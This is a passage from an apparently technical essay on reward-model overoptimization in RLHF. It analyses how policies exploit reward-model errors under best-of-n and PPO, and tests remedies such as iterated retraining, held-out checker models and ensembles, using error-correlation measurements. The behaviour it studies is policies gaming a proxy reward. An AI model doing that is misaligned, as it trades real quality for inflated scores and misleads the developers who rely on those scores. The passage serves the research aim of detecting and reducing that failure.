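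The case for this view combines results from papers that were mostly not written to defend it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written from a statistician's perspective, describes the exploitation of reward-model errors as decision-making under misspecification, meaning that the model class cannot represent the true function however much data it gets. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) come closest to the full argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trace overoptimization to misspecification combined with the policy's drift toward new responses, but do not compare it with value overestimation.

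### Errors that feed back into training

Suppose every bootstrapped update adds an upward error of ε to a value estimate. The target also contains the estimate for the next state, which has an error b of its own, shrunk by the discount factor γ. The new error is therefore ε + γ × b. Starting from zero, repeated updates produce errors of ε, then ε(1 + γ), then ε(1 + γ + γ²), and so on toward a limit:

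long-run error = ε / (1 − γ)

The table shows how an error of 0.1 per update grows.

| Number of updates | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.34 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 10.00 |

This arithmetic assumes the same error in every state and at every update, which real training does not produce, but it explains how Q-learning could value losing roulette bets at more than $20. Underestimates accumulate in the same way. If a pessimistic rule makes each target 0.1 too low, the long-run error at γ = 0.99 is −10, so the strength of the correction matters a great deal in value-based reinforcement learning.

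Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, derive the same factor for the quality of the agent's decisions. They compare each value estimate with its ideal target, computed from the same estimates but with exact knowledge of the rewards and of how states change. The return that an agent loses by acting on its estimates is at most

1/(1 − γ) × (average shortfall below the target under the best policy + average excess over the target under the agent's policy)

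A reward model that scores a finished response poses a one-step problem. The policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and no later state follows. Setting γ to 0 gives the corresponding bound:

quality lost ≤ amount by which the model underrates the best response + amount by which it overrates the chosen one

If none of a reward model's scores is wrong by more than 0.1, the highest-scoring response is at most 0.2 worse than the best one available. Errors of the same size in a value estimate's targets could cause a loss up to 100 times as large at γ = 0.99. A reward model has no loop that turns small errors into large ones, so it can do serious harm only if it is badly wrong about a particular response.

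Best-of-n sampling provides good evidence for the sceptic. It involves no policy training, value estimates or bootstrapped targets, yet Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell under best-of-n too. Overoptimization can therefore occur without feedback, and a remedy that mainly keeps small errors from accumulating would have no accumulation to prevent in this case.

The two errors are harder to separate when developers use PPO, which trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the final reward from a partly written response. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* attributes part of over-optimization to severe overestimation in this value function. It changes the Bellman operator, the rule that produces the bootstrapped targets, to discourage responses unlike those in the data. But the paper traces the overestimation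 to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. The reward model would still score such responses too highly, even if a better value function can steer the policy away from them.

DPO may contain a hidden version of the loop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes DPO and related methods one token, or word piece, at a time. In this analysis, the trained policy implies a value estimate for each possible next token, and the value of a partial response depends on all of these estimates, including those for tokens that never follow it in the data. A smaller β makes this value more optimistic and more dependent on such tokens. The policy can therefore fit the preference labels well and still write poor responses, for the same reason that an offline agent overrates actions it has never seen. This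 theoretical account of why DPO might overoptimize does not extend to a separate reward model that scores whole responses.

### Errors that experience corrects

An agent that can act can also test its estimates. Suppose it values an action at 7, but taking the action always ends the episode with a reward of 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each attempt removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate falls to 5.70 after ten attempts and 5.24 after twenty. The agent tries actions that look good, so overrated actions tend to receive the most correction. This reduces overestimation but, as the Atari results showed, is too slow to prevent it altogether.

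An online agent's search leads it to evidence that corrects its errors. A frozen reward model never receives this correction, and RLHF training makes the responses it overrates more likely, which increases the influence of its errors.

Supporters of the remedies can reply that offline reinforcement learning has no such correction either, and that pessimism helps there. Jiang and Xie explain why by considering an agent that must choose among actions using only old records of their rewards. Suppose the records contain 1,000 trials of action A, with an estimated reward of 0.70 and a confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.73, but only four trials of action B, with an estimate of 0.90 and an interval from 0.40 to 1.00. An agent that picks the highest estimate takes B, although that estimate may be high only because the four trials were lucky. A pessimistic agent compares the lower bounds of the intervals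 instead, and so takes A.

If every interval contains the true reward, the second rule limits how much reward the agent can lose by not choosing the best action. The chosen action's true reward is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best action. The agent therefore loses no more than the gap between the best action's true reward and its lower bound. Like Xu and colleagues' guarantee for PET, this guarantee requires good data about only one good option.

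This reply shows that pessimism does not depend on feedback or later correction. Its weak point is that the intervals must contain the true value. For actions tried at random, statistical theory supplies valid intervals. For larger problems, Jiang and Xie's guarantee assumes that the model class contains the true value function of every policy considered, so it excludes misspecification. An ensemble of reward models replaces the interval with the spread of its members' scores. If the members share an error, as with response C earlier, even the lowest score is too high.

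### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If missing correction is a major cause of overoptimization, restoring it should help. Developers can restore it by collecting new labels on the trained policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), partly because their reward models had been trained on few high-scoring responses and were unreliable on them.

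In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models had 70 million and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of responses that the latest policy had written to 1,000 instructions. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly all versions of the experiment with eight random seeds and used a very weak KL penalty, so that the policies could move far from the reference policy.

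After the first round, policies more than about 200 nats from the starting policy had negative gold scores. When each round's policy training restarted from the original model, gold scores in the fourth round stayed positive even at these distances. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed with each round. The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far.

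The version that pooled labels across rounds had more data in later rounds, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimization. A second version trained each reward model only on the latest round's labels, which separates the effect of more data from the effect of labeling the policy's own responses. It did somewhat worse than pooling but still much better than the first round, with no more data. New labels on the policy's own responses therefore help even when they don't increase the amount of data, as the argument about correction predicts.

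However, correction left some overoptimization even after the fourth round, and most versions improved little after the third. In every round, the reward model's score distribution moved away from the gold model's again once the policy had gone well beyond the labelled responses. An online agent corrects its estimates as it acts, but these reward models were updated only between rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights also had trouble recovering from earlier overoptimization, even though their reward models had improved.

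Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from different rounds into an ensemble. With the 70-million-parameter models, the mean of their scores did not clearly improve on using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, both the mean and the minimum did much better, and by the fourth round they approached the results from pooling all the labels. New labels helped more reliably, but ensembles may also help when their members have learned from different policies' responses.

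The gold model limits what this experiment can show about human feedback. Its labels correct the proxy wherever the two differ, so every round brings the proxy closer to the gold model. New labels from human annotators would not correct a mistake that they make consistently.

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether retraining the reward model could help without new labels. In their theory, the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. Training gives it the best overall fit to the responses in the data, which come from the starting policy. As the policy changes, a different fit would be better, but the reward model does not change. Unlimited labels on the original responses would not remove this error, because noise did not cause it.

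Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons and gives each pair of responses, y and y′, a weight:

weight = (new probability of y × new probability of y′) / (starting probability of y × starting probability of y′)

Pairs that the current policy is likely to write then get more weight. In a small test with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units, ordinary training improved the policy at first and then made it worse. Two retrained reward models were enough to bring the policy close to the optimum.

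They tested the method for language models on summaries of Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Ordinary PPO with a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time on average over three seeds. The new method reached 73.6% with three stages of training.

A separate single-seed comparison shows where the improvement came from. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the original policy.

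| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001, because exact weights would vary enormously between pairs. On its own, this step gives a pair that has become a million times as probable only 1.4% more weight. The experiment shows that the combined procedure works, but it is weak evidence that reweighting corrected a misspecified reward model.

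### Using a second model to check the first

The sceptic's third argument concerns what a double estimator does when its components are reward models. Suppose models A and B score three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | True quality | Score from A | Score from B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.05 |
| Q | 2 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.90 |
| R | 1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.55 |

If A chooses the response and B scores it, A chooses Q. B's score of 1.8 is much closer to the true value than A's 4.0, so the developer gets a more accurate estimate, but the user still gets Q even though P is better. In van Hasselt and colleagues' Double DQN, the lower value goes into a training target for the preceding state, where it can change later decisions, but a finished response has no preceding state to update.

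Developers could instead imitate Double Q-learning by switching between A and B at random during training. In the simplest reinforcement-learning methods, the update from one response is

update = score × gradient of the logarithm of the response's probability

If a coin toss decides which model supplies the score, the average update is

((score from A + score from B) / 2) × gradient of the logarithm of the response's probability

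This equals the update from training on the mean of the two scores, so the procedure is a two-member ensemble with extra noise from the coin toss. The equality is only approximate for PPO, which limits the size of its updates. In the example, the mean corrects A's mistake about Q but still ranks R first, because both models overrate R. Switching therefore gives the policy no more protection than averaging would.

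The double estimator is more useful for measurement, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' test of best-of-64 sampling. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) explains that if B is unbiased and independent of A, B's average estimate is the true value of A's choices, weighted by how often A makes each one. That average can be too low for Q-learning, which needs the value of the best option. But it is the right quantity for a developer evaluating best-of-n with model A, who needs to know how good A's choices are on average.

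Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one model and scored the responses with the other, held-out model. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the held-out model's scores were lower, which showed that the policy had begun to exploit the model it was trained on. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review of reward learning for language models, also uses the gap between the optimized model's score and a held-out reference model's score as the measure of overoptimization. Developers can use this gap to decide when to stop training, but the held-out model does not change what the policy learns before then.

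*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Netflix uses a similar split to compare rules for choosing which version of a feature to launch. Netflix chooses the winning version using data from some of each experiment's users and measures its benefit on the rest. This removes the optimizer's curse but leaves a small downward bias, because a choice based on fewer users is slightly worse. Netflix applied the method to 123 past experiments, estimated that a new rule would increase the total benefit by 33%, and adopted the rule.

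Netflix's check works because the held-out users' behavior directly measures each version's effect. With reward models, the check comes from another learned model. If A had chosen R in the example, B's score of 3.5 would have wrongly confirmed that R was good.

Splitting data can also fail if the rule being evaluated is still fitted to the evaluation data. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, studied rules that give a treatment to the people with the highest predicted benefit. One common precaution trains the outcome model on data separate from the evaluation data but still fits the rule to all the data. The rule therefore still adapted to noise in the evaluation data, and the optimistic bias grew. Fitting the rule itself on separate data reduced the bias by 58 to 92% in tests with known effects.

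But that estimate describes rules fitted to part of the data, not the final rule fitted to all of it. Splitting the labels between reward models has the same limitation. If a developer measures overoptimization in a policy trained on half the labels, a final policy trained on all of them may have more or less.

### When the second model repeats the mistake

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, constructed an example in which splitting the data has no effect at all. It concerns data-driven decisions in general, not reward models. A decision-maker chooses a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of y_max at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. The decision-maker has unlimited, noise-free data from treatment levels chosen uniformly at random, and fits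 a straight line through the origin:

predicted outcome = β × t

Least squares sets β to the average of t × outcome divided by the average of t². The second average is 1/3. The first is the area under the triangular outcome curve, y_max/2, multiplied by the average position of that area, (1 + t₀)/3. Dividing gives

β = (1 + t₀) × y_max / 2

The line always slopes upward, so the decision-maker chooses t = 1, where the predicted outcome is β and the true outcome is 0. The table gives three cases with a peak outcome of 10. The typical error is the root mean square error over all treatment levels.

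| Position of the peak, t₀ | Typical error of the line | Predicted outcome at t = 1 | True outcome at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.82 | 7.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 9.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 9.95 | 0 |

As the peak moves to the right, the line fits the data better on average, but its prediction for the chosen treatment gets worse. The large errors occupy a smaller part of the range, and the optimizer chooses a treatment from that part. Splitting the data cannot help, because a second line fitted to a separate, unlimited sample would be identical to the first. The lines in an ensemble would also be identical, so optimizing their mean, their minimum or an uncertainty-penalized estimate would still select t = 1.

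The example looks artificial because the outcome collapses abruptly near the end of the range. Bastani and colleagues needed that collapse because they used only one input. They argue that with many inputs, a model can be wrong in many more places without losing much average accuracy.

A more flexible model may still have the problem. In their second example, the model class contains the truth. Refugees can be assigned to location A or B and have one personal characteristic, x. The outcome is b × x in both locations, so assignment makes no difference. But nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data can hardly show whether x matters in both locations or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep estimates stable, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then wrongly predicts that people with negative x would do better in A. Its recommended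 assignments appear to gain about 0.2 × b, although the true gain is zero. New samples produce nearly the same coefficients, so splitting the data fails to expose the error here too. Unlike the bias from misspecification, this bias would disappear with enough data in a fixed problem.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement across 43 locations, with outcomes designed so that no assignment policy could raise average employment. Methods that used a prediction model to evaluate the new assignments still estimated gains of about 60%. Published studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22 to 75%. The simulation shows that the same kind of evaluation can yield estimates of that size when there are no gains, but it does not show that the published gains were false.

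These examples do not show how large the systematic errors of reward models are, because reward models are neural networks, which are far more flexible than a straight line. Still, there are reasons to expect some systematic error. Coste and colleagues note that researchers choose a gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for any finite network to represent. The first example also resembles the earlier one about summary length, in which both reward models continued a trend past the point where it held.

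But value estimates can also have systematic errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues' polynomial curves overestimated values even without random noise, though a second set of curves fitted to other sample points could have given different estimates. In Bastani and colleagues' first example, a second line has exactly the same error as the first. The success of a double estimator or an ensemble therefore depends less on whether an error is random or systematic than on whether the other models share it.

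One method that Bastani and colleagues recommend avoids dependence on a second model by using real outcomes. It starts from the model's predictions, then corrects them with the cases in which the old policy happened to make the same choice as the new one:

estimated value = average of (prediction for the new policy's choice + weight × (actual outcome − prediction for the actual choice))

The weight is the probability of the actual choice under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The estimate is unbiased, however poor the model is, if these probabilities are known, the old policy has some chance of making any choice the new one might make, and the evaluation data are separate from the training data.

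For language models, the old records soon contain too few relevant cases as the new policy moves away from the starting policy. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the logarithm of this weight averages 10 over the new policy's responses, which corresponds to a weight of about 22,000. Even a very large set of labeled responses from the starting policy would include almost none of the responses the new policy usually writes. An unbiased measurement at that distance therefore requires human judgments of the new policy's own responses.

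## How much error do reward models share?

The three views differ on the average correlation ρ between the errors that different reward models make on the same response. If ρ is near 0, an ensemble removes most of the error, as supporters of the remedies hope. Extra members add almost nothing if ρ is near 1, as the sceptic expects. The middle view is right only if ρ is in between.

### What correlation does to an average

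Suppose J reward models score the same response, and each model's error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The error of their mean score is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by J². There are J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Therefore

variance of the mean error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

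With five models, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average error is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the models' errors were independent, it would be 0.2. As the number of models J grows, the variance falls toward ρσ², which is 0.5 here. This limit is the variance of the error the models share. The remaining variance, (1 − ρ)σ², comes from errors specific to each model, and averaging divides only this part by J.

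The effective ensemble size is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

At ρ = 0.5, five members count as 1.67 independent ones, and an unlimited number count as two. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on combining several models while generating text, derives the same expression and converts it into accuracy. By its formula, five models that are each right 69% of the time would together be right 87% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 74% at ρ = 0.5. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise accuracy above 76%.

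### How much of the remaining error a search can find

Afrin and Shihab connect this variance to best-of-n sampling. Let v be the variance of the mean error. If the errors average zero over the responses to a prompt and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, then

average overestimate of the selected response ≤ √(2v log n)

The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each of the n errors. Under the assumption about large errors, each term in the sum averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (log n)/λ + λv/2. Setting λ = √(2 log n / v) minimizes this expression and gives the bound. The proof does not require the errors on different responses to be independent.

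The next table applies the bound to the best of 32 responses. Its last two columns give the actual averages when quality and errors are both normally distributed and quality has a variance of 1. The quality lost is the difference in quality between the selected response and the best of the 32.

| Ensemble | v | Bound | Actual overestimate | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
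| Five models, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Five independent models | 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The bound is loose but ranks the three cases correctly. Five correlated models cut the actual overestimate by a third, and five independent ones would cut it by three quarters.

More search can cancel the whole benefit of an ensemble. With ρ = 0.5 and unlimited members, v is 0.5, and the bound at best-of-1,024 is 2.63, the same as for a single model at best-of-32. Going from 32 to 1,024 samples raises the policy's KL divergence from 2.5 to 5.9 nats, well within the range that Coste and colleagues explored.

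Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that use earlier scores to choose what to try next, but only if the errors on each new response still average zero given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition because training moves the policy toward responses that the reward models overrate, so the bound gives no guarantee for PPO.

### Errors with heavy tails

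The bound also fails if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose chance of exceeding x falls roughly as exp(−x^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Its bound for best-of-n grows as (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 32 to 1,024 responses multiplies this bound by 1.4 when θ is 2, as in the normal distribution, by 2 when θ is 1, and by 4 when θ is 0.5.

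Heavier tails in the error also limit how much best-of-n can improve true quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n when quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of quality. With normal errors, the quality of the selected response keeps rising toward the limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off below the limit. With even heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the quality of a response picked at random.

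To see why, suppose half the responses are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and one of them gets a very high score. The table shows the odds that this response is worth 1 rather than 0.

| Error distribution | Score of 3 | Score of 6 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 12 | 245 | 294 million |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

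To reach the same score as a good response, a bad response needs an error one point larger. If errors are normally distributed, the larger error becomes ever less likely relative to the smaller one as scores rise. If errors follow Student's t distribution, the two become almost equally likely at extreme scores, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples and found that quality rose throughout with normal errors but never rose noticeably above its starting level with the heaviest-tailed errors.

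These results offer an explanation for the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues' model of independent normal noise could not produce. Another explanation needs no heavy tails, only errors that vary more for bad responses than for good ones. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-n can then end up worse than random choice even with normal errors. For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives an approximate point at which the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one:

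n* = exp((difference in mean scores)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

A modest difference in the spread of scores can determine whether a search is safe. If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 and about 3,000 when it is 1.25.

The evidence about tails in real reward models is fairly reassuring for small searches. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. They also had four reward models choose among up to 256 answers to math problems. No model showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy when it saw both the question and the answer. When the researchers withheld the question, accuracy under one reward model peaked at four samples on the harder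 problem set and was six percentage points lower at 256. But a pool of 256 responses is too small to reliably reveal errors that occur once in 10,000, which PPO may find.

The variance formula can be misleading if such errors exist. Suppose one model overrates a response by more than 10 points once in 1,000 responses, and the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³. The mean of five independent models is more than 10 points too high about once in 25,000 responses, usually because one model is off by more than 50. The minimum is too high by that much only when all five models are, about once in 10¹⁵. Heavy tails make pessimism far more useful against member-specific error. If the five models share the rare error, the mean and the minimum are both more than 10 points too high once in 1,000 responses, the same rate as a single model.

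### Measurements on trained reward models

Afrin and Shihab audited five public reward models: three versions of a DeBERTa model, one Gemma model and one Mistral model. Two small language models, with 360 million and 500 million parameters, each generated up to 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts, and a separate Llama reward model scored the responses for quality. A four-member ensemble that included all three families had an effective size of 1.56 on one language model's responses and 1.49 on the other's. By the formula, these sizes correspond to ρ values of 0.52 and 0.56.

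Compared with a single DeBERTa model, the four-member ensemble reduced the average overestimate of the selected response from 1.19 to 0.80 in one case and from 1.27 to 0.69 in the other. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Because the larger ensemble also contained different models, the audit does not separate the effect of its size from the effect of which models it included.

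An effective size of 1.5 may also be too low, because errors in the Llama model's quality scores look like errors that the reward models share. If the Llama model scores a good response too low, all four reward models appear to overrate it. Suppose four reward models had independent errors with a variance of 1, and the quality scores had independent noise of the same variance. Each measured error would then have a variance of 2, half of it shared, and the measured effective size would be 1.6. Four independent models could therefore have produced nearly the result that Afrin and Shihab observed. The estimate could also be too high, because an error that the Llama model shares with the reward models does not show up.

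Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two quality scores with independent errors, but they could confirm it only in simulations. They found that the scores of two held-out reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. With so little agreement between measures of quality, no estimate of shared error on open-ended prompts can be precise.

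GSM8K avoids this problem because a program can check each answer. Afrin and Shihab had the 360-million-parameter model write 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and tested every combination of the five reward models. Averaging the scores of all five selected a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. No other rule for combining scores clearly beat the mean. The mean chose a right answer on 10.0% of the problems, and the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each did so on 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The best single model, which the researchers picked using separate data, chose a right answer on 7.5%. At least one of the 32 answers was right on about 37% of the problems, so every method chose a wrong answer on most of the problems where a right one was available.

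This result fits the middle view, but it comes from one task and a weak language model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt. With so few correct answers, the test could not have detected a small difference between the mean and the pessimistic rules.

The best-of-64 test by Eisenstein and colleagues allows another rough estimate. The chosen summaries gained 2.21 points under the reward model that selected them, 1.96 under other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 under models from other runs. If the scores are roughly normal and equally spread, dividing the smaller gains by 2.21 gives correlations between scores of 0.89 and 0.76. Part of this correlation arises because all the models' scores partly reflect real quality. If quality accounts for half the variance in scores, the correlation between errors is about 0.77 for models from the same run and 0.52 for models from different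 runs. Five ensemble members would then count as 1.2 or 1.6 independent ones. If quality accounts for 70% of the variance, the error correlations fall to 0.62 and 0.20. Nobody knows the true share, but in both cases using different pretraining seeds removes a considerable part of the shared error.

Other studies of trained reward models report only how much the models' scores differ. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), for example, the median variance between ten models' scores for the same response exceeded 3.81 in every dataset. This variance includes the error specific to each model and any differences in the models' zero points, but measuring the error they share requires more than their scores.

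### Measurements on language-model judges

Researchers have measured correlations more thoroughly for language-model judges. None of these studies covers conventional reward models trained to output a score, and most record only whether each judge was right or wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could not have raised that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were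 independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on a task closer to a reward model's, picking the better of two responses to a prompt. The main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two different instructions each. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, their errors had a mean correlation of 0.206, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. On two other datasets, the same judges were equivalent to 3.36 and 2.89. Part of this correlation arises because some pairs are hard for every judge, and adjusting for difficulty reduced it to 0.111.

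Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned two judges from the same Qwen model that differed only in training seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with a mean of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge increased the panel's effective size by only 0.11. This is consistent with the finding that pretrain ensembles of reward models outperform fine-tune ensembles.

More accurate judges had more error in common. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 of the RewardBench pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gave them an effective size of 1.41 independent judges. Combining six frontier judges with five open-weight ones raised the effective size to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3%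 for the three frontier judges alone. Effective size measures how independent the votes are, not how accurate they are, and a panel of weak judges can score well on it because much of their error is random.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency on a much larger scale. They compared the answers of 349 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared origins. If reward models follow the same pattern, building each member of an ensemble on a better language model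 would make the members more accurate but their errors less independent.

In a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is more like scoring responses than answering multiple-choice questions is. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Noise in the human ratings inflates this figure, just as noise in the Llama model's scores could have inflated Afrin and Shihab's.

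Correlations between right-or-wrong verdicts may understate how much error continuous scores share. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied 28 language models that approved or rejected claims, solutions and programs. They assumed that each verdict comes from comparing a hidden score with a threshold, and estimated the correlation between the models' hidden scores. For open-weight models from different families, this correlation averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. If each model is wrong half the time, a hidden correlation of 0.6 produces a correlation of only 0.41 between right-or-wrong verdicts, and less if errors are rarer. Kohli's 0.39 and Li and Hai's 0.6 could therefore describe similar amounts of shared error.

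| Study | Members | Mean correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrin and Shihab | 4 trained reward models | 0.52–0.56 | 1.49–1.56 |
| Kohli | 9 language-model judges | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier judges | 0.56 | 1.41 |

At correlations between 0.2 and 0.6, a five-member ensemble is equivalent to 1.5 to 2.8 independent members. That favors the middle view over the other two, but all of these correlations come from ordinary responses or small searches. The correlation may be quite different on the responses that a policy reaches after long training.

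### The missing measurement for critics

If critics share as much error as reward models do, and the remedies still work on critics, then shared error cannot be the main obstacle. But no one seems to have published a measurement of how correlated critics' errors are. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) notes that the error variance of an averaged value estimate ranges from σ²/k for k uncorrelated members to σ² for identical ones, but does not measure where real critics fall in that range. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (2023) assumes uniformly distributed errors and shows that an ensemble of fixed size can overestimate at one time and underestimate at another because the errors change during training.

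Researchers more often vary the number of critics and record how well the agent performs. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), cutting an ensemble from ten critics to two lowered the average success rate from 73% to 69% for one algorithm and from 37% to 30% for another. The eight extra critics helped somewhat, but many different levels of correlation between the critics' errors could produce such a drop.

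The correlation should be easier to measure in critics than in reward models, because a simulator can supply the true values. Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulator this way to measure overestimation.

A simple calculation suggests that some critics share more error than reward models do. Suppose J critics train toward a target that contains the mean of their estimates for the next state, and each adds an independent fitting error with a variance of 1. If errors in successive states are independent, the long-run variance V of the mean error satisfies V = 1/J + γ²V, so V = 1/(J(1 − γ²)). The shared target gives every critic the same error, with a variance of γ²V. For two critics and γ = 0.99, this shared variance is 24.6 out of a total of 25.6, so the correlation between their errors is 0.96. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.68. If each critic instead learned only from its own estimates, as Ghasemipour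 and colleagues recommend, the correlation in this model would be zero.

TD3's two critics train toward the same target, yet the clipped minimum usually improved returns, probably for two reasons. First, actions available in the same state often lead to similar next states, as bets in roulette do, so much of the error they inherit from next-state values is the same and does not affect which action looks best. Second, bootstrapping applies a small correction many times. At a correlation of 0.8, the minimum's average shift of −0.25 can grow to −25 at γ = 0.99, enough to offset an upward bias that accumulates in the same way. An ensemble of reward models corrects each score only once, so it needs members with more independent errors for a comparable benefit.

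A fair comparison would therefore include only errors that can change a choice. These are errors in a critic's relative values for actions in the same state and in a reward model's relative scores for responses to the same prompt.

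## Does disagreement reveal the errors that optimization finds?

The ensemble minimum and the uncertainty penalty lower a response's reward when the ensemble's reward models disagree about it. They protect against reward errors better than averaging does only if the models disagree about the overrated responses that a policy learns to produce.

### What the spread of scores contains

For a given response, we can write the score from ensemble member j as

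score_j = quality + c + u_j

where c is the shared error and u_j is the error specific to that member. Subtracting the ensemble's mean score gives

score_j − mean score = u_j − mean of all the u's

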